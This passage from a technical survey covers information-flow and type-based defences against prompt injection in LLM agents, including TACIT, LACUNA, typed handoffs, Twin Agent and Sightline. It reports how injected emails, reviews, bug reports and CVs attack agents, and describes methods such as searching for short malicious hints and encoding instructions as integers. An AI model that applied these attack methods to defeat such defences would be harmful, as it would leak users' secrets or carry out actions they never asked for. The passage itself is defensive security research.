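- **Timing and termination.** A pure function can take longer for one secret than for another. An agent that measures the delay learns one bit, and it could learn more by submitting more programs.
- **External commands.** The compiler can't check a separate program that the agent starts, so TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

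In the later version, an agent can send a classified value to any site on an approved list, for example to log in with a password it can't see. The list should therefore leave out sites where an attacker could read what the agent posts.

### 131 attempts to extract a secret

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone with authority, such as an administrator replacing passwords. They ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper and checked whether any secret appeared in the agent's output.

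| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Trials without a leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model, resisted every injection without the wrapper, so the wrapper improved its results on only two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 provides stronger evidence for the types because it gave up secrets in eight of those 11 without the wrapper. The perfect scores with the wrapper show that the implementation worked in these trials. The argument that it would also stop a cleverer attacker depends on the type rules, because the trials didn't test either model's best attempt to defeat them.

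Sonnet completed more tasks with the wrapper, but the wrapper probably didn't make it better at its work. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Odersky and colleagues suggest that their setup may explain the difference.

### Ordinary work in typed programs

The team also adapted AgentDojo to TACIT and compared the results with those published for CaMeL. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed and the number of successful attacks across all four suites:

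| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues' claim that the two systems' task completion is comparable is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high TACIT was 29 percentage points behind on workspace tasks and 21 behind on Slack. The one successful attack on TACIT was a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user, which the policy allows.

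In these tests, emails, files and reviews arrived in the wrapper, so it hid untrusted text as well as secrets from the main model, much as FIDES hides text in variables. The purity rule may have been looser than in the main system. The published definitions of tools such as `sendMoney` don't require a capability, and the model's instructions include a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. If functions inside `map` could call these tools, a file's contents could determine a payment, and hiding the text would explain more of the low attack count than the types would.

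Writing typed programs had little effect on agents' scores on two benchmarks of ordinary work. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured results and the compiler's feedback. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

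On τ²-bench, models had to rewrite only between 0.3% and 7.9% of their programs, and most of those only once. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, Scala uses a dollar sign to insert a variable into text, and models often failed to account for this when writing prices.

TACIT's team offers a coding agent built on it, called ATC, and Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* describes CapybaraClaw, an agent that runs continuously and uses the same approach.

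### LACUNA: a typed gap in the program

TACIT leaves the agent's loop to other software. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the model inside the program. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)`, called a typed hole, wherever the program needs a value of type `T`, and the model writes code to produce that value when execution reaches that point. The model's code can contain more holes, so an agent can divide a task into smaller ones or build its own loop.

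To fill a hole, LACUNA inserts the model's code into the surrounding source text, compiles it with the same settings as the rest of the program, and runs it if the compiler accepts it. The compiler checks the new code statically, even though the main program is already running.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the mail assistant contains this hole:

```
val left: Int = agent("pay the plumber 120 euros, return the new balance")

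// the model writes:
sendMoney(plumber, 120)
"The new balance is 880"                   // error: text, not an Int
```

LACUNA rejects both lines before running either, so the plumber has not been paid when the agent tries again. A system that ran the code without checking it would pay the plumber before reaching the error, and might pay again on the next attempt.

With capture checking turned on, a hole's position in the program also determines its permissions. Code the model writes in a hole can use only the variables, functions and capabilities available at that point. A programmer can therefore place one hole where the code may read files and another where it may use the network. Code in the first hole can't send what it reads, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so.

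LACUNA also relaxes a limit on classified data. In TACIT, the main model has to write the function passed to `map` without seeing the contents. In LACUNA, that function can contain a hole for a trusted local model, which reads the contents and writes code to suit them. The local model's code must also be pure, so it can be tailored to a contract but can't send the contract anywhere.

Zhao and colleagues ran LACUNA on the same AgentDojo suites. It completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and suite. But seven attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high, out of about 950 for each model. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs, and that a programmer who grants too many capabilities makes misuse easier.

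LACUNA's results on other tasks depended heavily on how well the model wrote Scala. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. On τ²-bench, the same model completed 76.0% of tasks, compared with 90.0% when it used ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is large, though Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 29.1% of tasks, closer to its own baseline of 33.2%, although the compiler rejected 89% of its code in the telecom tasks.

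These figures limit what we can conclude from TACIT's better results on τ²-bench. Requiring typed programs evidently hurts an agent's performance in some cases. The two teams used different models and ran the agents differently, and LACUNA's team turned off the models' reasoning.

The type checker could eventually do some of a validator's checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest holes that require a value with a certain property, such as a number between 1 and 1,000. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) adds types with such conditions to Scala. Its checker assumes that the functions used in these conditions are pure but doesn't yet enforce this, and the paper proposes using capture checking to do so.

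### Checking before the run or during it

*Untaken branches.* The clearest advantage of a static check is that it covers code that doesn't run. CaMeL missed a leak that depended on a skipped assignment. A similar program for TACIT might begin:

```
var rich = false
balance.map { b => if b > 10000 then rich = true }    // error
```

The function changes a variable outside itself, so it isn't pure, and the compiler rejects it whatever the balance is. LLMbda also prevents this leak, but its interpreter has to stop the program partway through.

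A compiler's error messages depend on the program's text and types, not on the contents of a classified file, so TACIT can return them to the model in full. It still has to hide errors that occur while a program is processing a secret. CaMeL has to censor its error messages, and Randori shows the model errors only from practice runs.

*Flexibility.* CaMeL's version of Python doesn't let a program define its own functions, whereas TACIT accepts most of Scala. Odersky and colleagues explain that the compiler can check functions one at a time because each function's type lists the capabilities it can use. But TACIT's wrapper only separates classified data from unclassified data, whereas FIDES can record who may read each email. FIDES can also let the model read hidden text and then restrict what the model does next. TACIT's main model can never read a classified email, so it can't choose its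 next tool based on the email's contents.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, which has a model write a program for a task on a website and then runs it. The program can call a model again if fixed rules can't interpret the page. Only 13 of 627 programs included such a call, and 11 of those 13 used it, so most of these tasks evidently didn't need a model to read anything once the program was running.

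A system can combine compile-time and run-time checks. TACIT checks file paths, commands and web addresses at run time, because a program may compute them while it runs. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding other run-time checks to the library, such as limits on how often an agent can use a tool. *ETAS* (2026) describes a language for agents that combines the two kinds of checks differently. Like CaMeLoT, the language can check the order of operations, which a list of capabilities can't express.

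The theory behind capture checking is well developed. *What's in the Box* (2025) contains proofs, checked in Lean, that a formal model of the type system is sound and that capabilities can't escape their scope. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the proofs to types that can allow or exclude whole kinds of capability. But Scala's documentation calls the feature itself "still highly experimental and unstable". TACIT also lacks a theorem like LLMbda's. Odersky and colleagues write that pure functions guarantee noninterference for classified data, but they leave to future work a proof that safe mode keeps those functions pure.

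## Which values may pass from untrusted text into a privileged decision?

TACIT's main model can't choose its next step based on a classified email, but many tasks require that. Costa and colleagues categorized AgentDojo's tasks and found that the main model has to see part of a tool's result in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks. In those tasks, some information has to pass from the model that reads untrusted text to the model that chooses the tools.

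A validator could decide what passes by rejecting all sentences and accepting only values too small to contain one. Unlike a row number from libjpeg, a sentence has no valid range to check. "Could we meet on Friday at three?" and "Forward the last ten messages to this address" are both ordinary English, and a validator that tried to separate harmless sentences from harmful ones would be another injection filter.

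### Four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, build agents on this principle. They keep Willison's two models but let the quarantined model return four types of value to the privileged one: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list that the developer has vetted. The quarantined model can combine these into structures and short lists. They call the result a handoff.

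For an agent that arranges meetings, the quarantined model's output looks roughly like this:

```
suggested_times: list of Slot     // the privileged model reads this
description:     hidden text      // it can pass this on but not read it
```

The agent enforces the format with structured outputs, a feature of many model services that restricts a model's output to a given format. An injected email can still control which slots the quarantined model returns, but it can't make the model return a sentence instead.

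### Three agents with and without handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a defended one.

In the shopping agent, the attacker writes a product review. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. It still reads the rest of the product page as text, so the design protects against malicious reviewers but not malicious sellers. The team tested the agent on 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no reviews, so GPT-4o wrote some, and the team added an injection to one review of the product the user wanted. The injection claimed the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page.

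In the calendar agent, the attacker is the person the user wants to meet. The quarantined model turns that person's emails into a list of suggested times. The privileged model compares the list with the user's calendar and either books a meeting or proposes other times, which a separate model puts into a reply. The tests covered 100 pairs of simulated people, and the attacker used the injection to request the user's whole calendar.

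In the bug-fixing agent, the attacker writes the bug report. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and returns a bug category, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place has a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planner that sees this handoff but not the report writes three repair plans in plain English. A quarantined judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then works from the chosen plan and the handoff. The team tested the agent on 180 real bugs, using an injection that asked it to create an unrelated file.

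The table gives percentages:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

The defence made no real difference to the first two agents' usefulness, since the gains amount to three shopping requests and one meeting. The bug-fixing agent fixed 42 fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues say this is because ordinary language is important in bug reports. A programmer can learn where to look from a category and some line numbers, but not what the user expected the program to do.

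### Ordering types by how much they can carry

FIDES can treat yes-or-no answers less strictly than free text because it can add a type to each label. Costa and colleagues order the types by the amount of information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email gets the label ((U, L), bool). Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model inspects the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. Costa and colleagues argue that this limits the emails' influence on the main model to one bit. They left the feature out of their AgentDojo tests because they considered it unnecessary for most of the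 tasks.

The order compares single values and doesn't add them up. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context that has received 20 yes-or-no answers still has type bool, even though an attacker may have chosen all 20. A policy that relies on the one-bit limit therefore also has to count the answers.

### How many bits fit in a handoff?

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the formula for such limits. If N different outputs can get through a channel that adds no randomness, its capacity in bits is

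C = log₂ N

The formula holds for any model because it depends only on what the surrounding program lets through. *The LLMbda Calculus* applies the same limit to an agent that endorses one of n email categories, where an attacker gets at most log₂ n bits.

The calendars in the tests of Jacob and colleagues cover seven days with nine one-hour slots each, or 63 slots. The researchers recommend a small upper limit on the length of lists but don't specify one. With a limit of five, and counting lists of every length from zero to five:

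N = 1 + 63 + 63² + 63³ + 63⁴ + 63⁵ = 1,008,443,584

log₂ N ≈ 29.9 bits

This is roughly the capacity of four characters of plain text at seven bits each. The agent doesn't need all of it. If ordinary code sorts the list and removes duplicates, N falls to 7,666,240 and the capacity to 22.9 bits, and the agent loses only the order in which the other person listed the times.

For the shopping agent, two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits per review. The scores on a page with 21 reviews could therefore carry about 145 bits. If ordinary code computes the median of each score and the privileged model sees only the two medians, the scores for the whole page carry at most 6.9 bits, because the median of an odd number of scores is always one of those scores and so has the same 11 possible values.

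These limits apply to a single handoff. Someone who answers the calendar agent ten times can send ten lists, which together can carry up to 299 bits.

### One hostile reviewer

The median also limits how far a single reviewer can move the result. Suppose five honest reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker adds a review that gets a 0:

| | Honest reviews only | With the hostile review |
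|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 8.2 | 6.8 |

One extra score generally can't push the median past the honest scores next to the middle, but this is little protection when there are few reviews. If the only two honest scores are 2 and 9, a single attacker can put the median anywhere between them. This is one reason to give the privileged model the number of reviews. An attacker who writes more than half the reviews can set the median to anything.

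The protection also requires the quarantined model to read each review in a separate call. If it read them all together, an injection in one review could dictate the scores for the rest.

### Can a number contain an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues argue that integers and decimal numbers can't carry an injected command because a command requires free text. This isn't true of numbers without a size limit, since computers already store text as numbers. The standard codes for the letters p, a and y are 112, 97 and 121, so the word "pay" can become a single integer:

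112 × 256² + 97 × 256 + 121 = 7,364,985

An instruction of 100 characters fits in a number with about 240 digits. The number could do harm only if the privileged model decoded it and obeyed the result. A model that expects a line number is unlikely to do this, but a flow rule is meant to avoid depending on predictions about the model's behaviour.

Limiting a value's size removes most of the problem. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, and a developer can consider every one. A file number has to match an existing file, and code can check a line number against the file's length. Even a 64-bit integer can hold only eight characters of text.

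Lists raise the same problem, because if the permitted choices were the letters of the alphabet, a list of unlimited length could spell out any text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such "decoding attacks".

The text that each choice stands for must also be trustworthy. The bug-fixing agent replaces each file number with the file's path before the privileged model reads the handoff. If an outsider could add a file to the project and name it, the path could contain an instruction, and the privileged model would read it even though the file number was valid.

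### Correct types and false values

A value can have the right type, fall within its limits and still be false. Suppose a seller posts dozens of glowing reviews of a kettle that leaks, and none of them contains an injected instruction. The quarantined model scores them accurately, both medians are 10, and the agent buys the kettle.

The bug-fixing agent could do more damage. A false report might cause the quarantined model to return the category "improper permissions" and the lines of code that check passwords. The privileged model would then look for a fault in working code and might weaken the password check.

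Jacob and colleagues place attacks that supply false information outside their threat model, because they define prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task, and false information leaves the task unchanged. They do list as a limitation of their design that an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into producing an irrelevant handoff.

The distinction matters because the types limit what an attacker can make an agent do. False review scores can lead the agent to buy the wrong kettle, but they can't make it visit another site and enter the user's card number. The distinction is less helpful to a user who has paid for the wrong product. In the shopping tests, an attack counted as successful if the agent visited the right product's page and then chose something else. Enough false scores of 0 could have the same effect, but the threat model would exclude them.

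The tests don't measure this risk. Each agent faced one fixed injection, and none of the three injections contained a request for a particular score, time or line number. The zeros in the table show that commands did not get through, which the design already implies.

*The LLMbda Calculus* calls cases like the false payment request that defeated Randori the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences, and notes that CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT ran into similar cases. A validator can catch a false value only if it has trusted data to compare it with, such as the size of Firefox's own pixel buffer. The calendar agent can check every suggested time against trusted data, the user's calendar, so a false time leads at worst to a meeting that nobody else attends. The shopping agent can check the price against the user's budget, but it has no trusted source for whether a kettle leaks.

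### Who controls the release of a secret?

When an agent lets a handoff influence a privileged decision, it endorses the handoff, whether or not the code calls it that. The theory of when such relabelling is safe began with secrets. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, use this program, in which z is secret and x and y are public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z) else skip
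```

The program is meant to release z when x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy another secret into z controls what it releases. Declassification is robust if attackers can do neither.

To state this precisely, let c[a] be the program with an attacker's code a inserted at the places the attacker controls. Let μ and ν be two states of memory, and let ∼ mean that the attacker can't tell two results apart. For every pair of attacks a and a′ whose runs finish,

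c[a](μ) ∼ c[a](ν)  ⟹  c[a′](μ) ∼ c[a′](ν)

If one attack cannot distinguish two secrets, no other attack can. Myers and colleagues' type system enforces this by allowing `declassify` only on trusted data and only where the program-counter label, pc, is trusted.

The calendar agent can't meet this standard. The other person influences what the agent reveals by proposing times, because the replies show which of those times the user has free. Jacob and colleagues counted only leaks of event descriptions, which is reasonable because arranging a meeting requires revealing some free time.

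Myers and colleagues allow for such cases with a weaker property, qualified robustness. In their example, a program sells information, lets an untrusted customer choose between two secret items, and endorses the customer's choice. To analyse the program, they replace every endorsed value with an arbitrary one, reasoning that a programmer should endorse a value only if the security policy doesn't depend on it.

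A developer can test a handoff in the same way, by asking whether the agent's action would be acceptable for every value the type allows. It would be acceptable to book a meeting in any free hour, but not to send a payment to an arbitrary account number.

### Who controls when endorsement happens?

Even a good validator can be dangerous if an attacker decides when it runs. Suppose a validator accepts an account number from an emailed invoice because the user has asked the assistant to pay that invoice. If an email could trigger the same code by itself, any stranger could send an invoice and have its account number accepted. The number would pass the same check, but the user's request, which was the programmer's reason for accepting it, would be missing.

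The typing rule for endorsement prevents this. Leaving out its conditions on secrecy and on the value's original label, it is:

```
       ℓ ⊔ pc  ⊑  label(v)
  -------------------------------
    pc ⊢ v := endorse(e, ℓ)
```

Here ℓ is the new label and v is the variable that receives the value. If the user's request led to the endorsement, pc is T and the number can go into a trusted variable. If the stranger's email led to it, pc is U and the compiler rejects the program. Similarly, LLMbda's `endorse` has no effect in untrusted code.

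A yes-or-no answer can undermine this protection. In the FIDES example, the emails determine whether the assistant believes someone has requested a meeting. If a policy treats that answer as trusted, the steps that follow count as trusted too, and they may include further endorsements. A single bit can then decide whether the agent accepts an account number, so counting bits can understate an attacker's influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes a restricted form of `endorse` that addresses a version of this problem, in which endorsed code leads to more code containing endorsements.

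*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a condition on secrecy, that a program should endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Its example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can submit a bid defined as hers plus one. If the auctioneer endorses this bid, Bob wins at the lowest possible price without learning what Alice offered.

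The same trick would work on a calendar agent whose quarantined model could read the user's calendar as well as the emails. An email could ask it to suggest Monday if the calendar mentions a job interview and Tuesday otherwise. Both answers are valid slots, and the day of the meeting would reveal whether the calendar mentions an interview. Jacob and colleagues' design avoids this by giving the calendar only to the privileged model.

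*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) compares a strong attacker, who can tamper with untrusted data throughout a program, with a weak one, who can act only through the statements that relabel data. It proves that, for every well-typed program in the paper's small language, each attack by the strong attacker is equivalent to some attack by the weak one. The Rocq proof checker has verified the result. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on what an attacker could do through the relabelling statements.

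An agent gets this benefit only if untrusted text has no other route to the privileged model. The shopping agent doesn't get it, because its privileged model reads the seller's description directly.

### Hints of 100 characters

The bug-fixing results show how much an agent can lose when only small values get through. In *Twin Agent* (July 2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues try short pieces of free text instead. Their Explore Agent reads everything, including the bug report, but can't act. The Safe Agent takes the actions without ever reading the report. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters.

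A hint can be short because it contains only what the Safe Agent needs for its next step. Hu and colleagues compare this to video compression, which stores the differences between frames instead of every frame in full. A hint can still carry far more information than a typed handoff. With 95 printable characters available, a 100-character hint can carry 100 × log₂ 95 ≈ 657 bits, about 22 times as much as the list of five meeting times. The Explore Agent can also send a new hint at every step.

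The Safe Agent's instructions also include a reminder that hints are untrusted, and a model checks each hint and blocks any that looks like an injection. The table gives the results for fixed attacks as percentages. The team used finance and customer management tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, a set of simulated business tools.

| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
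| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2 | 97.0 |
| | No communication | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0 | 10.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0 | 3.3 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7 | 26.7 |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3 | 3.3 |

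Twin Agent fixed about as many bugs as the undefended agent, whereas typed handoffs had lowered the share of bugs fixed by 23 percentage points. The two studies used different selections of bugs, so the comparison is approximate. Completion of AgentDojo's Slack tasks also fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large drop that the benchmark's average doesn't show. The team gave CaMeL three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten, which lowered its completion rate slightly from about 35%.

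Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used another model to search for short hints that would make the Safe Agent run a harmful command, then put each hint in a bug report with an instruction for the Explore Agent to copy it. When they tested that step alone, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In full runs, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When the team reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. Whether an attack succeeds therefore appears to be partly random, and an attacker can try again by filing another bug report.

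Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. A hint can satisfy its type and still contain a command, because an instruction to delete a file fits easily into 100 characters. The defence relies on the assumption that no short injection can both evade the detector and persuade the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues call the system secure by design but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. Under FIDES's rules for strings, the first hint the Safe Agent read would make its context untrusted.

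## Why are labels lost in a model's context, weights and memory?

A single hint would taint the Safe Agent's whole context because nobody can tell which of the model's later words it affected. In an ordinary program, a compiler can determine from the statement `c := a + b` that data flows from `a` and `b` to `c`. A language model contains no such statements. It applies the same weights to every prompt, and the path information takes through the model depends on the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

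Labels are also lost in a model's weights and an agent's memory. Training data shapes the weights, the numbers the model learned, but leaves no label in them. An agent's memory can keep a sentence for months after the program has lost the record of who wrote it.

### How one token reaches another

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. These lists pass through many layers, most of whose work treats each position separately. Information moves between positions only through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of values from itself and the positions before it:

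oₜ = Σ aₜₛ vₛ,  with  aₜₛ = exp(scoreₜₛ) / Σ exp(scoreₜᵢ)

Here vₛ is the value at position s, and scoreₜₛ measures how relevant position s is to position t. Both sums run over the positions up to t.

Suppose attention at position t covers three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An exponential is never zero, so even the least relevant token gets some weight. The model repeats this calculation in many parallel heads and in every layer. Information from a stranger's email can pass to the word after it in one layer, and from there to the last word of the prompt in a later layer. Any output token may therefore depend on every token before it, so the only label that is always safe is the join of all the labels in the context.

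A program can break the connection by masking, which means setting the score to minus infinity so that the weight is exactly zero. The mask has to apply in every head and layer, and to every position that could pass the information on. If the email is masked only for the last word, its information can still reach that word through the word after the email. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this rule in Lean, showing that if no chain of attention leads from a piece of text to an output, small changes to the text have no first-order effect on that output. Masking attention alone isn't enough for some newer models, which replace part of their attention with layers that move information between positions in another way.

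The simplest complete mask is to run the model again without the text. The second output can't depend on text that the model didn't receive in that run. Deleting the text from an existing conversation is weaker, because the model's earlier replies may repeat its contents. The program must label and remove those replies too.

### Why low influence doesn't prove independence

A developer would like to drop the labels on text that the model ignored. Xu and colleagues studied language model calls in open-source programs that fill blanks in a prompt with data such as a search query or a document. In 12–14% of cases, the output showed no sign of the data in a given blank. Joining the labels of all the inputs overstates the flow in these cases, but the program can drop the extra labels only if it can identify those cases.

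Attention weights don't reliably show which inputs influenced an output. An input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so an input with a tiny weight can still matter. If one token has weight 0.999 and value 1, and another has weight 0.001 and value 5,000, the second supplies 5 of the total of about 6. A model can also attend to a token without using it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, that token is a punctuation mark that separates parts of the data.

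Another approach is to measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. This fails when the model is confident. Let p be the probability of the token that the model chose, and z the raw score behind that probability. Then

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

The factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999, and any sensitivity measured this way shrinks by the same factor. If the stranger's email makes the assistant answer "yes" with near certainty, a slight change to the email barely moves the probability, even though a different email would have produced "no". Confident answers are common. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives had a combined probability of less than 1%.

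Removing one input at a time can fail to show which inputs affect the output when two inputs contain the same information. If two emails both give the meeting time as three o'clock, removing either one leaves the assistant's answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues measured how well different scoring methods separate inputs that affect the output from inputs that don't, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On duplicated content, removal scored between 54.0 and 68.8.

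A more basic limit of all these measurements is that they examine one prompt, whereas noninterference covers every value the restricted input could have had. An attacker can make changes of any size, and text can affect the output through what it doesn't contain. If the assistant pays a bill early only when an email includes the word "urgent", an email without that word determines that the bill isn't paid early, although nothing in the email stands out.

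### Measuring flow in bits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. They make small random changes to the numbers that represent a piece of text and estimate how much the model's next token would reveal about those changes.

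In one example, an agent screens job applicants. The developer's instructions require five years of experience, but one applicant's CV contains a command to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text, 27 to the developer's instructions and 16 to the rest. An investigator can use these numbers to help find the cause, but not to determine whether the influence was legitimate, because a CV is supposed to affect a hiring recommendation.

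A Lean proof shows that the estimate doesn't understate the flow for small enough changes to one particular prompt. The proof doesn't cover cases where the applicant writes a completely different sentence.

Xu and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. Their tool, Sightline, records how much attention each input receives as the model generates its output, and uses labelled examples to learn when that attention indicates that the model actually used the input. They choose a cut-off at which the tool misses about 1% of the true flows, averaged over the places in programs that call a model. At that cut-off, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels across four models. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

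The 1% figure depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set the cut-off. That assumption is reasonable for a developer who wants to understand ordinary software, but not for defending against an attacker, who can keep trying different wordings until one is missed.

### Relabelling an answer by running the model twice

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to use uncertain estimates of influence without trusting them. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns two results. A trusted source gives 8.4 million, and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The ordinary join makes the answer untrusted, although the trusted source was enough. The method works as follows:

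1. Run the model on all the documents and record its answer.
2. For each less restrictive label, keep only the documents allowed under that label and calculate how likely the model would have been to give the same answer.
3. Choose a label for which the answer remains nearly as likely.
4. Run the model again on only the permitted documents, and return the new answer with the new label.

The second step uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the tokens in an answer have an average probability of q (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 1/q. The program accepts a smaller set of documents if perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ:

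1/q(smaller set) − 1/q(all documents) ≤ λ

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the average probability is 0.80 with both search results, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the average is 0.75 with only the trusted result, perplexity rises to 1.33, and the program can try the trusted label. If the trusted page were about something else and the average fell to 0.20, perplexity would rise to 5, and the answer would stay untrusted.

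The fourth step provides the security, because the program discards the first answer and the model writes the second without seeing the attacker's document. An attacker may still fool the comparison. A mistake can make the new answer worse, but it can't put text derived from an untrusted document under a trusted label.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions using Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are old and small by today's standards:

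| Test | Result with the 7B model | Result with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 questions, 14 documents each: found every minimal label | 86% | 86% |
| News articles: improved the label where possible | 57% of 647 | 39% of 647 |
| News articles: improved labels that left out a needed source | 23% | 19% |
| Agent conversations: improved the label where possible | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Asking the model which documents it had used was much less reliable on the first test, succeeding 2% and 13% of the time. The figures for the news articles assume that the search always finds the relevant articles. With an ordinary search, the 7B model improved 50% of the labels, but 30% of those improvements left out a needed source.

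The program chooses a label after looking at all the documents, so the choice is still a small implicit flow. With two labels, the untrusted text can affect at most one bit, which is whether the program returns the answer based on everything or the one based on trusted text. This does little harm to integrity, since the trusted answer is what the model would have written without the attacker. The flow is a greater concern for secrets. In the first test, each of the 14 documents had its own label, so there were 2¹⁴ possible choices, and someone who could see which one the program made might learn up to 14 bits about the documents.

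The extra runs also take time. The number of runs depends on the labels present and, in the worst case, doubles with every added document. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest sorting the documents so that the least restrictive come first. In a transformer, the calculations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the program can drop documents from the end and reuse its calculations for the rest.

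### RTBAS: hiding text before the model acts

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents, but chooses the label first. Before each step, a screener reads the whole conversation and picks out the parts that matter for the next action. The program joins the labels of those parts and hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The model then chooses its tool call based on what remains. If the policy doesn't allow a call with that joined label, the program asks the user.

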